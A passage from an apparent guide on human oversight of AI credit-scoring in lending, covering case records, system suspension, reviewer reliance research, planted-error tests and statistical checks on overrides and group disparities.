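| Case | 25-04417, unsecured loan of €10,000 |
| System version | Scorecard 4.2, cut-off 640, lending policy of January 2025 |
| Main inputs | Income €2,900 a month; four years in the same job; three missed payments, January to March 2023 |
| Output shown | Score 628; predicted default risk 12 percent; recommended decline; main reason: missed payments |
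| Data corrections | None |
| Policy exceptions | None; debt payments are 31 percent of income, limit 40 |
| Reviewer's decision | Approve €10,000 at the standard rate |
| Reason code | L1, one-off event that is over |
| Evidence | Hospital letter covering January to March 2023; credit report with 22 months of punctual payments since |
| Explanation | "Missed payments match the hospital stay. No others on file. Back at work since April 2023." |
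| Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 31, may approve 620 to 639 up to €10,000 |
| Second person | Not required |
| Time | Opened 12 February 2025 at 10:04, decided at 10:21; 17 minutes |
| Outcome | Paid out 14 February 2025; no late payments by August 2026 |

The explanation connects the evidence to the main reason for the score in three short sentences. It gives the dates of the illness but not the diagnosis, which the reviewer did not need. The system can fill in most of the other fields, so the record takes the reviewer perhaps two minutes to complete.

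The record must include a copy of the inputs and output as they appeared on the screen at the time. If it only links to the customer's current file, later readers will see income figures that were updated after the decision. Corrections should be added as new entries, with the old ones still visible.

The bank needs the same record when the reviewer agrees with the system, since otherwise it can't compare the applicants its reviewers approved with those they turned down. The time field can overstate how long a review took, because seventeen minutes may include an unrelated phone call. But a reviewer who closes 40 files in 20 minutes has almost certainly not read them.

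The version field can be hard to fill in if the bank relies on an outside company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring systems that use other companies' general-purpose AI models. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes how builders of such systems may struggle to get the technical information they need to show that they comply with the AI Act. A lender in the same position can require the supplier by contract to announce every version change.

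A sensible minimum for keeping the record is four years, the period in the Earnest settlement. The AI Act's six-month minimum for automatic logs would let a bank delete them at least a year before it knew whether most of the loans were good.

### Suspending the whole system

An override corrects only one result, so reviewers can't keep up if a credit bureau's data feed fails and the system starts declining applicants because it reads every missing card limit as zero. The AI Act requires that someone be able to stop a high-risk system, but it leaves the bank to decide who stops it, when, and what happens next. The arrangement below is one way to do this, and its figures are only examples.

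The head of credit operations, the head of model risk and the manager on duty could each have the power to suspend the system alone. Requiring them to agree would delay the suspension while the system kept declining applicants. Restarting is less urgent, so it should require approval from the head of model risk and one of the other two. Any employee should be able to report a problem. The Earnest settlement similarly requires a way for anyone at the company to report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions.

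Some events justify stopping the system at once, such as a missing data feed, an unannounced version change, or the same file getting two different scores. Others justify stopping it only when they pass a threshold. If the bank makes 3,000 decisions a night and normally declines 30 percent, the nightly rate will usually vary by chance between about 28 and 32 percent. A rate of 36 percent is a reason to stop unless someone already knows the cause, such as an advertising campaign that drew riskier applicants.

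Forty wrong declines would move the rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so the bank should also count blank fields in each data feed. If reviewers correct the same field in five files on one day, the bank should check the feed.

For a model that is slowly getting worse, the OCC's 1997 bulletin listed four responses: move the cut-off, lend to a narrower group, build or buy a new model, or wait if the change looks small and temporary. A new model may take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, and a bank can't realistically stop lending for that long.

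When a bank stops the system, reviewers can't simply take over, because there are far too many applications. The bank can go back to the previous version of the model if the fault lies in a new one, but if it lies in the data, the old version will probably make the same mistakes. In that case, the bank can approve small loans to existing customers under a few written rules, send urgent cases to reviewers and hold the rest. If the fault only makes scores too low, it may be enough to suspend just the automatic declines.

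Held applications must not become declines by default, and the bank should tell applicants about the delay. The bank also has to deal with the decisions it made before the stop. It can use the case records to find every application that the faulty version or feed affected, rescore the declined ones and write to the people it wrongly refused.

The bank can rehearse stopping the system twice a year on a test copy, at least once at night and with one of the three decision-makers unavailable. The main measurement is the time between the signal and the last automatic decision. If the system spreads its 3,000 decisions over eight hours, it makes 375 an hour. A stop that takes 12 minutes therefore lets 75 more decisions through, and one delayed two hours until someone answers the phone lets 750 through.

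The rehearsal should follow a decision through to the customer, because stopping the scoring model may not stop the separate program that sends the letters. Staff should also test the written rules on some old applications and practise restarting the system. Afterwards, they should record what failed, who will fix it and by when, and start the next rehearsal with those points.

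## Setting up reviewers who can and do disagree with the system

A reviewer with the authority to override can still accept a wrong result or replace a right one. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, measures the first error as over-reliance, the share of the system's wrong results that people accept, and the second as under-reliance, the share of its right results that they reject.

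Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of the wrong results but also reject 90 of the 900 right ones. Their under-reliance is only 10 percent, but the total number of errors rises from 100 to 150, because they miss 60 and add 90. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make a bank's decisions worse. They have to reject wrong results without also rejecting right ones, and most experiments suggest that people find this hard.

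### The Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. In the lending half of the experiment, each applicant received the equivalent of €4.30, which was tripled, and then chose how much to send back to the lender.

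The researchers trained models to predict who would send back the most. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals then chose between two applicants in each of 12 rounds. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair model and a third with the generic one. The bankers earned whatever their chosen borrower repaid. Those with the generic model read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and their screens showed how each characteristic, including gender, raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

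The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without it.

This weak influence still changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they worked without AI. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The generic model also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with either model as without AI.

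Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. For a bank, the result is worse than either term suggests, because these overseers rejected much of the useful advice, yet their decisions still reflected some of the system's discrimination. The experiment is a limited model of loan review because the sums were small and participants could not read a hospital letter or ring an employer. It shows more about whether a person will resist a biased recommendation than about whether they can find a factual error in a file.

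In interviews, 13 of the participants said their role was to represent their employer's point of view, and they did not want to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override the system and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. If reviewers defer to company guidelines this much, a bank that wants them to question unfair declines has to tell them so in the guidelines.

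### When people ignore a score, follow it or use it selectively

American loan specialists also gave a good model too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 of them, with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each judged 50 real loan applications and earned ten cents for every correct decision. The AI had all the information that the specialists had, and everyone tried each of five set-ups:

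| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's estimate of repayment, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the estimate was above 70 | 67% |

The AI alone would have been right 82 percent of the time, and approving everyone would have been right 66 percent. Seeing the AI's full estimate helped the specialists so little that the gain may have been due to chance. They put too much weight on their own reading of the application, although it added no information to the AI's estimate. They followed the AI more often when they saw a plain yes or no based on the right threshold.

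That result doesn't mean a bank should hide the score, because the experiment was designed so that following the AI was the best policy. At a bank where reviewers have documents the model hasn't processed, the same screen could lead them to accept the model's mistakes.

Some people accept an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

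Accurate systems may make the problem worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, so improving the AI can worsen the combined performance of human and AI. If a system is right in 98 percent of cases, a credit officer who handles 46 cases a day will meet about one error a day and must read all 46 files carefully to find it.

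People can also follow a score for some applicants and ignore it for others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, shows that reliance varies widely. In a 2019 laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In one trial, judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70 percent of the time, while several other studies found frequent overrides. In sentencing, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted whether judges departed from the advice, and the departures were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The judges may have known relevant facts that the researchers didn't, but prejudice would produce the same pattern.

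A bank could have the same problem with a normal override rate. Suppose half the applicants below the cut-off share the reviewers' background, and reviewers approve 15 percent of that half and 5 percent of the other. The overall rate is 10 percent, which looks moderate, and every file may contain a respectable reason for the decision.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that reviewers can also be selective about which information they seek. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study also earned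 more if their borrowers repaid, which may be one reason the warning about discrimination had so little effect on them.

### Green's argument that required oversight can protect bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is the best-known criticism of relying on human oversight. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that little evidence supports any of the three approaches.

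An organisation can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion does not solve the problem, because people are poor at judging which outputs are wrong and often make harmful overrides. Under the documents that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should understand the system, disagree with it when necessary and weigh all the relevant information, but Green doubts that most people can do this reliably. A right to request human review afterwards leaves the work to people the decision has already hurt, who may not know they have that right.

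Green's second argument, about responsibility, is that vendors and officials face less pressure to justify the system itself if everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended its child-welfare risk score partly on the grounds that staff were willing to use their own discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. Neither argument required anyone to show that the staff or the judges corrected wrong scores.

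Green wrote about governments but noted that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. A lender could, for example, answer every complaint about its model by saying that a reviewer looked at the file. The reviewer would then take the blame for errors they could hardly have found in ten minutes with only a summary screen.

The main reply is that oversight sometimes works, so lawmakers should demand proof that it does. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It gives examples of successful oversight, including child-welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice and people who took over from a self-driving car in time. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked.

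Some field evidence supports this reply. The child-protection experiment *Better Together?* estimated the effect of staff deferring somewhat more often to high risk scores and found no significant benefit. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a study at a large European savings bank, found that giving a human adviser the final say over AI-based investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice. *Man and machine* cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These results show that Green's first argument does not hold everywhere.

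They are a much weaker answer to the second argument. Good results among child-protection workers are no evidence of how a bank's own reviewers perform, and the AI Act mentions automation bias without requiring a test for it. Until a lender has tested its reviewers, it cannot use them to justify accepting a weaker model.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

One proposed remedy is to hide the system's result until the reviewer has formed a view. Many experiments work this way. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants judged each loan application on their own before seeing the AI's advice. A reviewer who has already written down a decision to approve because the applicant's illness is over may find it easier to disagree when the system recommends declining.

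There is only weak evidence that reviewers make better decisions when they form a judgement before seeing the AI's signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong showed specialists the signal before the application in a tenth of cases and after it in the rest. They also varied whether specialists gave an estimate before seeing both. Neither change made a systematic difference to decisions or final estimates. But these specialists already relied heavily on their own judgement, and the method might help more where reviewers tend to defer to the AI.

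It is worth having reviewers record their own decision on some files before they see the system's recommendation, because the bank has no other way to see which decisions they changed afterward. If a reviewer wanted to approve 40 applicants and changed 38 of those decisions after seeing a recommended decline, the bank can examine the 38 to find out whether the system gave the reviewer new information or only pressure to agree.

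Even when reviewers cannot see the score, the way cases are chosen for review can give it away. If a bank refers only applicants who score from 620 to 659, reviewers know that each one is borderline before opening the file. Mixing in clear declines and randomly chosen cases makes the score harder to guess.

### Showing inputs, uncertainty and explanations

Reviewers can only find a wrong input if they can see it. A screen that shows the income the model used beside the income on the payslip lets them compare the two in seconds. Deciding how much else the screen should show is harder.

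In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested this on 8,860 British adults. Participants imagined applying for credit and judged five decisions, three of them wrong. Some saw a list of the data available to the algorithm, some saw which facts mattered most, some saw both, and some saw both plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

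The plain list of data worked best, with 82 percent of judgements correct, compared with about 75 percent for the version that included the rule. Almost everyone spotted a wrong input, whatever the explanation, but people with the data list were better at spotting faulty reasoning. When the algorithm had relied too much on one fact, 77 percent of them challenged the decision, compared with 59 percent of those with the rule. When it had ignored relevant facts, the shares were 51 and 31 percent.

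People with the fuller explanations did worse but were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that these explanations led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule and forget to ask whether the rule made sense. The participants were consumers, and trained reviewers may do better. But a bank that asks its reviewers whether they like the new explanations could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the explanations help.

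Explanations seem more useful in lending experiments where evaluators have other information to compare them with. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Signs that the algorithm contradicted itself helped evaluators disagree when they should. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that showing the reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed but made their overrides more selective, and that too much disagreement led to worse decisions. Lu and Zhang likewise found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company decided better when they had plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

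Suppose the system lists "unstable income" as a reason to decline an applicant whose bank statements show the same salary for four years. A reviewer who has the statements will notice the contradiction, but one who has only the explanation will probably find it convincing.

Showing uncertainty can also backfire. Sargeant and colleagues consider a system that puts a yellow flag on loan predictions it is unsure about. A lender may ignore the flag and decline an applicant based on a doubtful prediction. They worry most that a lender will override a tentative prediction that the applicant will repay and refuse the loan. A bank can guard against this by stating in its policy that a flag is a reason to check the file further and never a reason to decline.

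### Time, training and targets

The evidence for a minimum review time is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias. But in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the specialists who saw the most useful signal decided about 7 percent faster than those who saw the full estimate, and were right more often. A minimum of, say, four minutes can stop someone from approving a whole queue at once, but it doesn't ensure that they think about each file. To make reviewers think, the bank could have them name the document that most strongly contradicts the system's result, or state that they looked for one and found none.

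The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests a cheaper measure. Reviewers can record confirmations and overrides on the same form, so that an override takes no more effort.

Dreyfuss and Hoong review earlier research which found that training people out of biased judgement mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit stays within the subject taught. A general course on automation bias is therefore unlikely to help a credit reviewer much. Practice on the lender's own past errors, such as missing card limits and merged credit reports, is closer to the job. This practice should probably come early, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

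The practice files should include cases where the system was right and the reviewer's instinct was wrong. If every practice file contains an error, reviewers will learn to expect errors and start rejecting correct results. Reviewers should also be told how each case ended, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they rarely learned in their work.

Targets can undo these measures by discouraging overrides. Suppose confirming a result takes 10 minutes and overriding it takes 20. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer who confirms everything finishes 48 files, while one who overrides eight finishes 40. If the bank ranks its staff by files closed, the second reviewer ranks lower despite working the same hours. The bank could count an override as two files, or stop ranking people by volume. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small-business lending by Chen, Cheng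 and colleagues (2025), supports judging loan officers on the quality as well as the quantity of their loans.

Paying reviewers only for loans that are repaid makes agreeing with every decline the safest choice, because an approval that defaults counts against the reviewer, while a wrongly declined applicant never appears in the figures. Chan's participants also avoided explanations under this kind of bonus. An override quota would be no better, because reviewers could meet it by changing results at random. Managers can instead judge a sample of decisions by the evidence available at the time, and treat a well-supported override that turns out badly as acceptable work.

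### Reviewers who read an AI summary

By July 2026 banks were using AI for much of the routine work on a loan file. Accounting advisers told Thomson Reuters (2026) that this included refreshing credit scores, updating property values and matching terms across documents. A generative AI tool can also condense 60 pages into half a page for the reviewer.

Adding AI-written text to a prediction may have little effect by itself. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime, and some also received an analysis written by a language model. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Replacing the case file with a summary is a bigger change, because it removes the material a reviewer would use to disagree.

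Baum and Laux explain that two people with the same power to stop a decision may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it. The system's summaries are least reliable when the reviewer needs them to reveal a mistake. A reviewer who reads the hospital letter can notice that its dates match the missed payments. But if the system overlooked the dates when it recommended a decline, and then summarises the letter as "medical document supplied, relevance unclear", a reviewer who reads only that summary has no reason to object.

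Suppose the system misreads a decisive document in 5 of every 100 files. A reviewer with the originals might notice three of the five errors, but one with a summary based on the same misreading will notice almost none, however experienced or senior she is. She may still feel well informed, because fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The same paper cites earlier research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to deal with, which is also when a summary is most tempting.

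A bank can still use summaries to help reviewers navigate a file. Each statement can link to the page it comes from, and the reviewer can open the documents that would change the decision before confirming it. The tool should write the summary without access to the score or the recommendation, because it may otherwise select facts that support them.

Some firms may prefer to have a second model check the first. If two models each misread 5 percent of documents and their errors are unrelated, both will misread only about 1 in 400 documents. But models built on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model) can share errors, and if they always make the same mistakes, the second check catches none of them. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, includes shared errors in a formal model of oversight and shows that they make failures harder to prove.

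A check by a second model is not human review, however good the model is. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, and when two models agree, no person has examined or decided the applicant's case. If the second model clears 950 of 1,000 files and sends 50 to a reviewer, a person has reviewed only 50. The software check on the other 950 may be valuable, but the bank shouldn't tell an applicant or a supervisor that a person looked at those files.

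### Signs that review has become a formality

Bauer observes that outsiders can see whether a firm has appointed and trained an overseer, and that this says little about whether the person can actually override the system. The bank itself can see more, because its case records and document logs show how reviewers behave. Each of the signs below can also have a harmless cause:

| Sign | Possible harmless cause |
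|---|---|
| Simple and complicated files take the same few minutes | Reviewers read the long files before opening the case |
| Nobody opens the original documents | The decision depended on one figure on the first screen |
| Written explanations copy the system's reasons | The reasons were correct and complete |
| The override rate does not move after a data fault | The fault affected few of the referred cases |
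| Reviewers nearly always drop their first view once they see the score | The score included facts missing from the file |
| Overrides become rarer as the queue grows | The extra cases were easier |
| Managers reverse most overrides | A new reviewer is still learning the policy |

To help tell these apart, a manager can ask each reviewer to describe a mistake the system tends to make and the last time they overrode the system. A reviewer who can't answer either question has probably stopped looking for errors or has learned that disagreeing leads to trouble.

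A low override rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are deferring to the system. If the system is wrong in 2 percent of referred cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, they should override about 1 percent of the results. A reviewer who meets that standard still has about a 5 percent chance of going 300 files without an override. If a whole team made no overrides in several thousand files, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

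## Measuring whether overrides help

A lender can test fairly quickly whether its reviewers notice errors. It takes much longer to learn whether their overrides improve its lending, and for some overrides the lender never finds out. For example, a lender might receive 10,000 applications in a quarter, of which 6,000 meet the cut-off and 4,000 fall below it.

| Score | Applications | Reviewers approve | Reviewers decline | Override rate |
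|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the cut-off | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 5% (high-side) |
| Below the cut-off | 4,000 | 120 | 3,880 | 3% (low-side) |

The lender will eventually know how 5,820 loans turned out. It will know nothing about how the other 4,180 applicants would have repaid.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how often reviewers notice, and how often they reverse a result that was right. Very different combinations can produce the same rate, as with these four invented lenders, each of which reviews 1,000 cases:

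| Lender | System's errors | Errors corrected | Right results reversed | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 1 |
| B | 80 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 75 |
| C | 150 | 105 | 15 | 12% | 60 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 110 | 12% | 120 |

Lender A has a good model and attentive reviewers, while lender B's reviewers miss almost all of their model's errors. Lender C's reviewers correct the decisions of a poor model, and lender D's reviewers make a good model's decisions worse. Until April 2026, US guidance treated a high override rate as often a sign that the model needed rebuilding. That advice would help lender C, but lender D would be rebuilding a good model when the problem is its reviewers.

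The override rate is more useful for detecting change. If the lender with 4,000 failing applicants normally approves 3 percent of them, the quarterly rate will usually vary by chance between about 2.5 and 3.5 percent. A jump to 6 percent after a software update means something has changed, though someone still has to read the files to find out what.

### Loans approved below the cut-off

Eighteen months later, 12 of the 120 low-side loans, or 10 percent, have defaulted. Among ordinary approvals just above the cut-off, 7 percent have defaulted over the same number of months. This difference is not enough to conclude that the reviewers chose badly.

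But 120 loans are too few to support that conclusion. The 95 percent margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Even if the overridden applicants were as safe as the marginal approvals, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that 12 or more would default. To have a four-in-five chance of telling a 10 percent rate from a 7 percent one, the lender would need about 630 overrides. At 120 a quarter, collecting that many would take more than five quarters, plus the wait for the last loans to mature.

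The marginal approvals may also be the wrong comparison. Without the overrides, the lender would have declined these 120 people, so the effect on profit depends on whether their loans were worth making. If a good loan earns €600 and a bad one loses €5,400, as in the earlier example, the 108 good loans earned €64,800 and the 12 bad ones lost the same amount, so the overrides broke even. Given the margin of error, they could have gained or lost the lender up to about €36,000 a quarter.

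To judge the reviewers' skill, the lender should compare the 12 defaults with the number the model predicted for those applicants. If the model predicted 15 percent, or 18 defaults, the reviewers seem to have picked safer people than their scores suggested. Luck alone would produce a result this good a little less than one time in ten. The 12 defaults therefore look bad compared with the marginal approvals, neutral on profit and fairly good compared with the prediction. A report to management should state which comparison it uses and whether reviewers approved smaller loans than the applicants requested, since smaller loans are easier to repay.

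Splitting the results by reason code makes the samples even smaller. If 3 of 30 loans approved for one reason default, the true default rate could be from about 3 to 26 percent. A lender will usually have to combine several years of overrides before it can compare reasons.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) requires a lender whose scoring system uses age as a predictive factor to check periodically that the system still predicts risk. The CFPB suggests calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval as one method. The lender should count the 120 overridden loans separately so that they don't distort the result.

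### Declined applicants and the missing outcomes

The 300 high-side overrides produce no repayment data. The reviewers cost the lender €180,000 in lost earnings if all 300 applicants would have repaid, but saved it €180,000 if 60 of them would have defaulted. The lender's records are equally consistent with both outcomes, and the range between them is five times as wide as the range for the low-side loans.

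The lender can't fill the gap with the model's predictions, because the reviewers may have declined these people for reasons that weren't in the model's data. It can't use the 5,700 approved applicants as a substitute either, because reviewers saw no reason to decline them.

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of these applicants anyway. Of the next 300 people whom reviewers want to decline despite a passing score, the lender might pick 60 at random and offer them loans a fifth of the usual size. If 12 of the 60 default, the default rate is 20 percent, give or take 10 points. That is probably above the break-even rate of 10 percent, so the reviewers were probably right to decline. The experiment would have lost €7,200, which is small compared with the €180,000 that may be at stake each quarter. If only 3 of the 60 default, the reviewers are probably turning away good customers.

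The lottery has to be random, because a manager choosing the 60 would probably pick the safest-looking ones. The lottery should also exclude anyone whose documents show that they can't afford the loan, because a debt they can't repay would harm them. The results then cover only applicants declined for other reasons, and they may be too favourable, since a small loan is easier to repay than a full-sized one.

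A cheaper method is to check the 300 applicants' credit reports a year or two later. Some will have borrowed elsewhere, and their reports will show whether they repaid. But this covers only people whom another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms. The original lender also needs a legal ground to look up someone who is no longer applying.

A third method uses differences between reviewers. Suppose the lender assigns files at random, and half the team declines 240 of its 3,000 passing applicants while the other half declines 60 of its 3,000. The lenient half makes 180 more loans. If it has 18 more defaults, the extra loans defaulted at a rate of 10 percent. But with well over 100 defaults in each half, chance alone could move the difference in defaults by about 30 in either direction, so the method suits a lender with hundreds of thousands of applications better than one with 10,000.

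Outcomes are also missing for the 3,880 applicants whom both the score and the reviewers turned down. The default rate on the 120 approvals shows how well the reviewers chose, but not how many good borrowers they turned down. A second small lottery, approving a few of the 3,880 at random, could give an estimate of that number.

### Field studies of discretion and algorithms

A few studies have examined human discretion at real lenders, some using random assignment on a scale few banks could match. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) used an experiment at a large car lender that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human or automated underwriting. The machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2 percent more profit, carried higher interest rates and defaulted 6.8 percent less often. If 10 percent of the human-underwritten loans had defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the machine-underwritten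 loans would have.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, people's results got much worse while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about lenders' practice of sending difficult cases to people. But the experiment compared people and the machine underwriting loans separately. It did not test a reviewer who sees the machine's result and can override it.

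Incentives may explain part of the gap. Indarte (2021), discussing the paper in *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that the human underwriters fell furthest behind where strategic manipulation offered the largest gains. A lender could narrow that part of the gap by changing how it pays and supervises its staff, even if they got no better at judging risk.

An experiment that more closely resembled overriding produced a more favourable result for people. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers used a credit-scoring company's model to make monthly credit decisions. The researchers had the company give a randomly chosen half of the users a slider to adjust the model's score.

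The suppliers with the slider departed from the credit lines the model recommended. According to Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders followed these departures, so discretion seems to have helped. The researchers randomised who got the slider, but users chose which customers' credit lines to adjust. Comparing suppliers with and without the slider therefore gives stronger evidence than comparing adjusted and unadjusted customers.

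The two experiments are consistent with each other. A supplier that deals with the same customers every month may hear that one has just won a large contract, while a car-loan underwriter usually has only a stranger's file. The suppliers also started from the machine's score instead of replacing it. Both experiments predate today's models, and better models may leave less for people to add, as Agarwal and colleagues found in fact-checking.

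Newer work looks at lenders where AI already handles every application. Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people made all the lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have made them with the AI's help since then. The researchers could read the officers' written comments about matters such as business prospects, family support and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow problems. These comments can show which kinds of information make an override worthwhile. Comparing the three periods is less reliable because the AI-only years overlapped with the pandemic, so a change in defaults could reflect the economy.

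The pandemic also raises the question of what happens when conditions no longer resemble a model's training data. Khoei, in *When Models Fail*, points out that the degree of automation in car lending varies greatly between lenders and even within the same firm. One possible reason is that human reviewers protect a lender against sudden shocks that are absent from the model's training data. If that is right, an experiment in a stable year will underestimate the reviewers' value.

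A bank cannot learn from these results whether its own reviewers help. To find out, it could copy the slider experiment by letting reviewers override the system on a random half of marginal files and leaving the system's result in place on the rest. It would then compare all the loans in each half, including those nobody overrode, to measure what discretion adds. The bank would have to exempt applicants who have a right to human review, and an EU bank subject to Article 14 would still need someone able to step in on the half left to the system.

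### Tests with planted errors

A lender can test whether reviewers notice mistakes, without waiting for defaults, by planting errors in old files and sending them through the normal queue. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which files are tests. The lender must also make sure that a test file can't trigger a letter, a payment or a new credit check.

If reviewers catch 31 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 48 to 74 percent. The lender can be fairly sure that reviewers catch more than a third of such errors and miss some, but not that they catch more than half. If they catch 36 of 50 the next year, the increase of five could easily be due to chance. If ten reviewers split the 50 files evenly, each sees only five, which is far too few to rank them.

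The average can hide the most useful result:

| Planted error | Files | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Missing card limit | 20 | 18 |
| Stated income that doesn't match the payslip | 15 | 10 |
| AI summary that leaves out the dates of an illness | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 31 |

These reviewers are good at finding missing card limits but poor at noticing what a summary leaves out. More training on card limits would waste time. Requiring them to open the original letter might help a lot.

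The test also needs files that the system decided correctly, because a reviewer who rejected every result would catch all 50 planted errors. If reviewers reverse 18 of 200 correctly decided files, they wrongly overturn 9 percent of correct results. If the system gets 2 percent of 1,000 cases wrong, reviewers with these rates would correct about 12 of the 20 errors and introduce about 88 new ones. The planted errors should include both wrong approvals and wrong declines, since reviewers may be alert to only one kind.

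Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because the person who plants them has to think of them first. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being tested. A high catch rate is therefore weaker evidence than a low one, because reviewers who miss most of the errors in a test are unlikely to do better in their normal work.

### Comparing groups of applicants

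Suppose the 4,000 applicants below the cut-off are 2,000 women and 2,000 men. Reviewers approve 72 of the women, or 3.6 percent, and 48 of the men, or 2.4 percent. A common test divides this gap of 1.2 percentage points by the gap that chance would typically produce, about 0.54 points, to get a z-score of about 2.2. If reviewers treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear less than 3 percent of the time.

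That is a reason to look further, and it doesn't yet show unequal treatment. The lender should first check whether the two groups had similar scores. They might break down like this:

| | Women: applicants | Women: approved | Men: applicants | Men: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 500 | 30 (6%) |
| Further below | 1,000 | 12 (1.2%) | 1,500 | 18 (1.2%) |
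| Total | 2,000 | 72 (3.6%) | 2,000 | 48 (2.4%) |

Here reviewers treated women and men with similar scores identically. The whole gap arises because more women had scores close to the cut-off. If the gap had remained within each row, the lender would have more reason to worry.

The lender should next find where in the process the gap arises. One group's files may reach a reviewer less often, or reviewers may ask one group for missing documents and decline the other. The gap may also come from just two of twenty reviewers. The lender should then compare pairs of files with nearly the same score and the same problem, where the reviewer approved one applicant and declined the other. If the only visible difference is that one applicant got a phone call, the lender can fix that.

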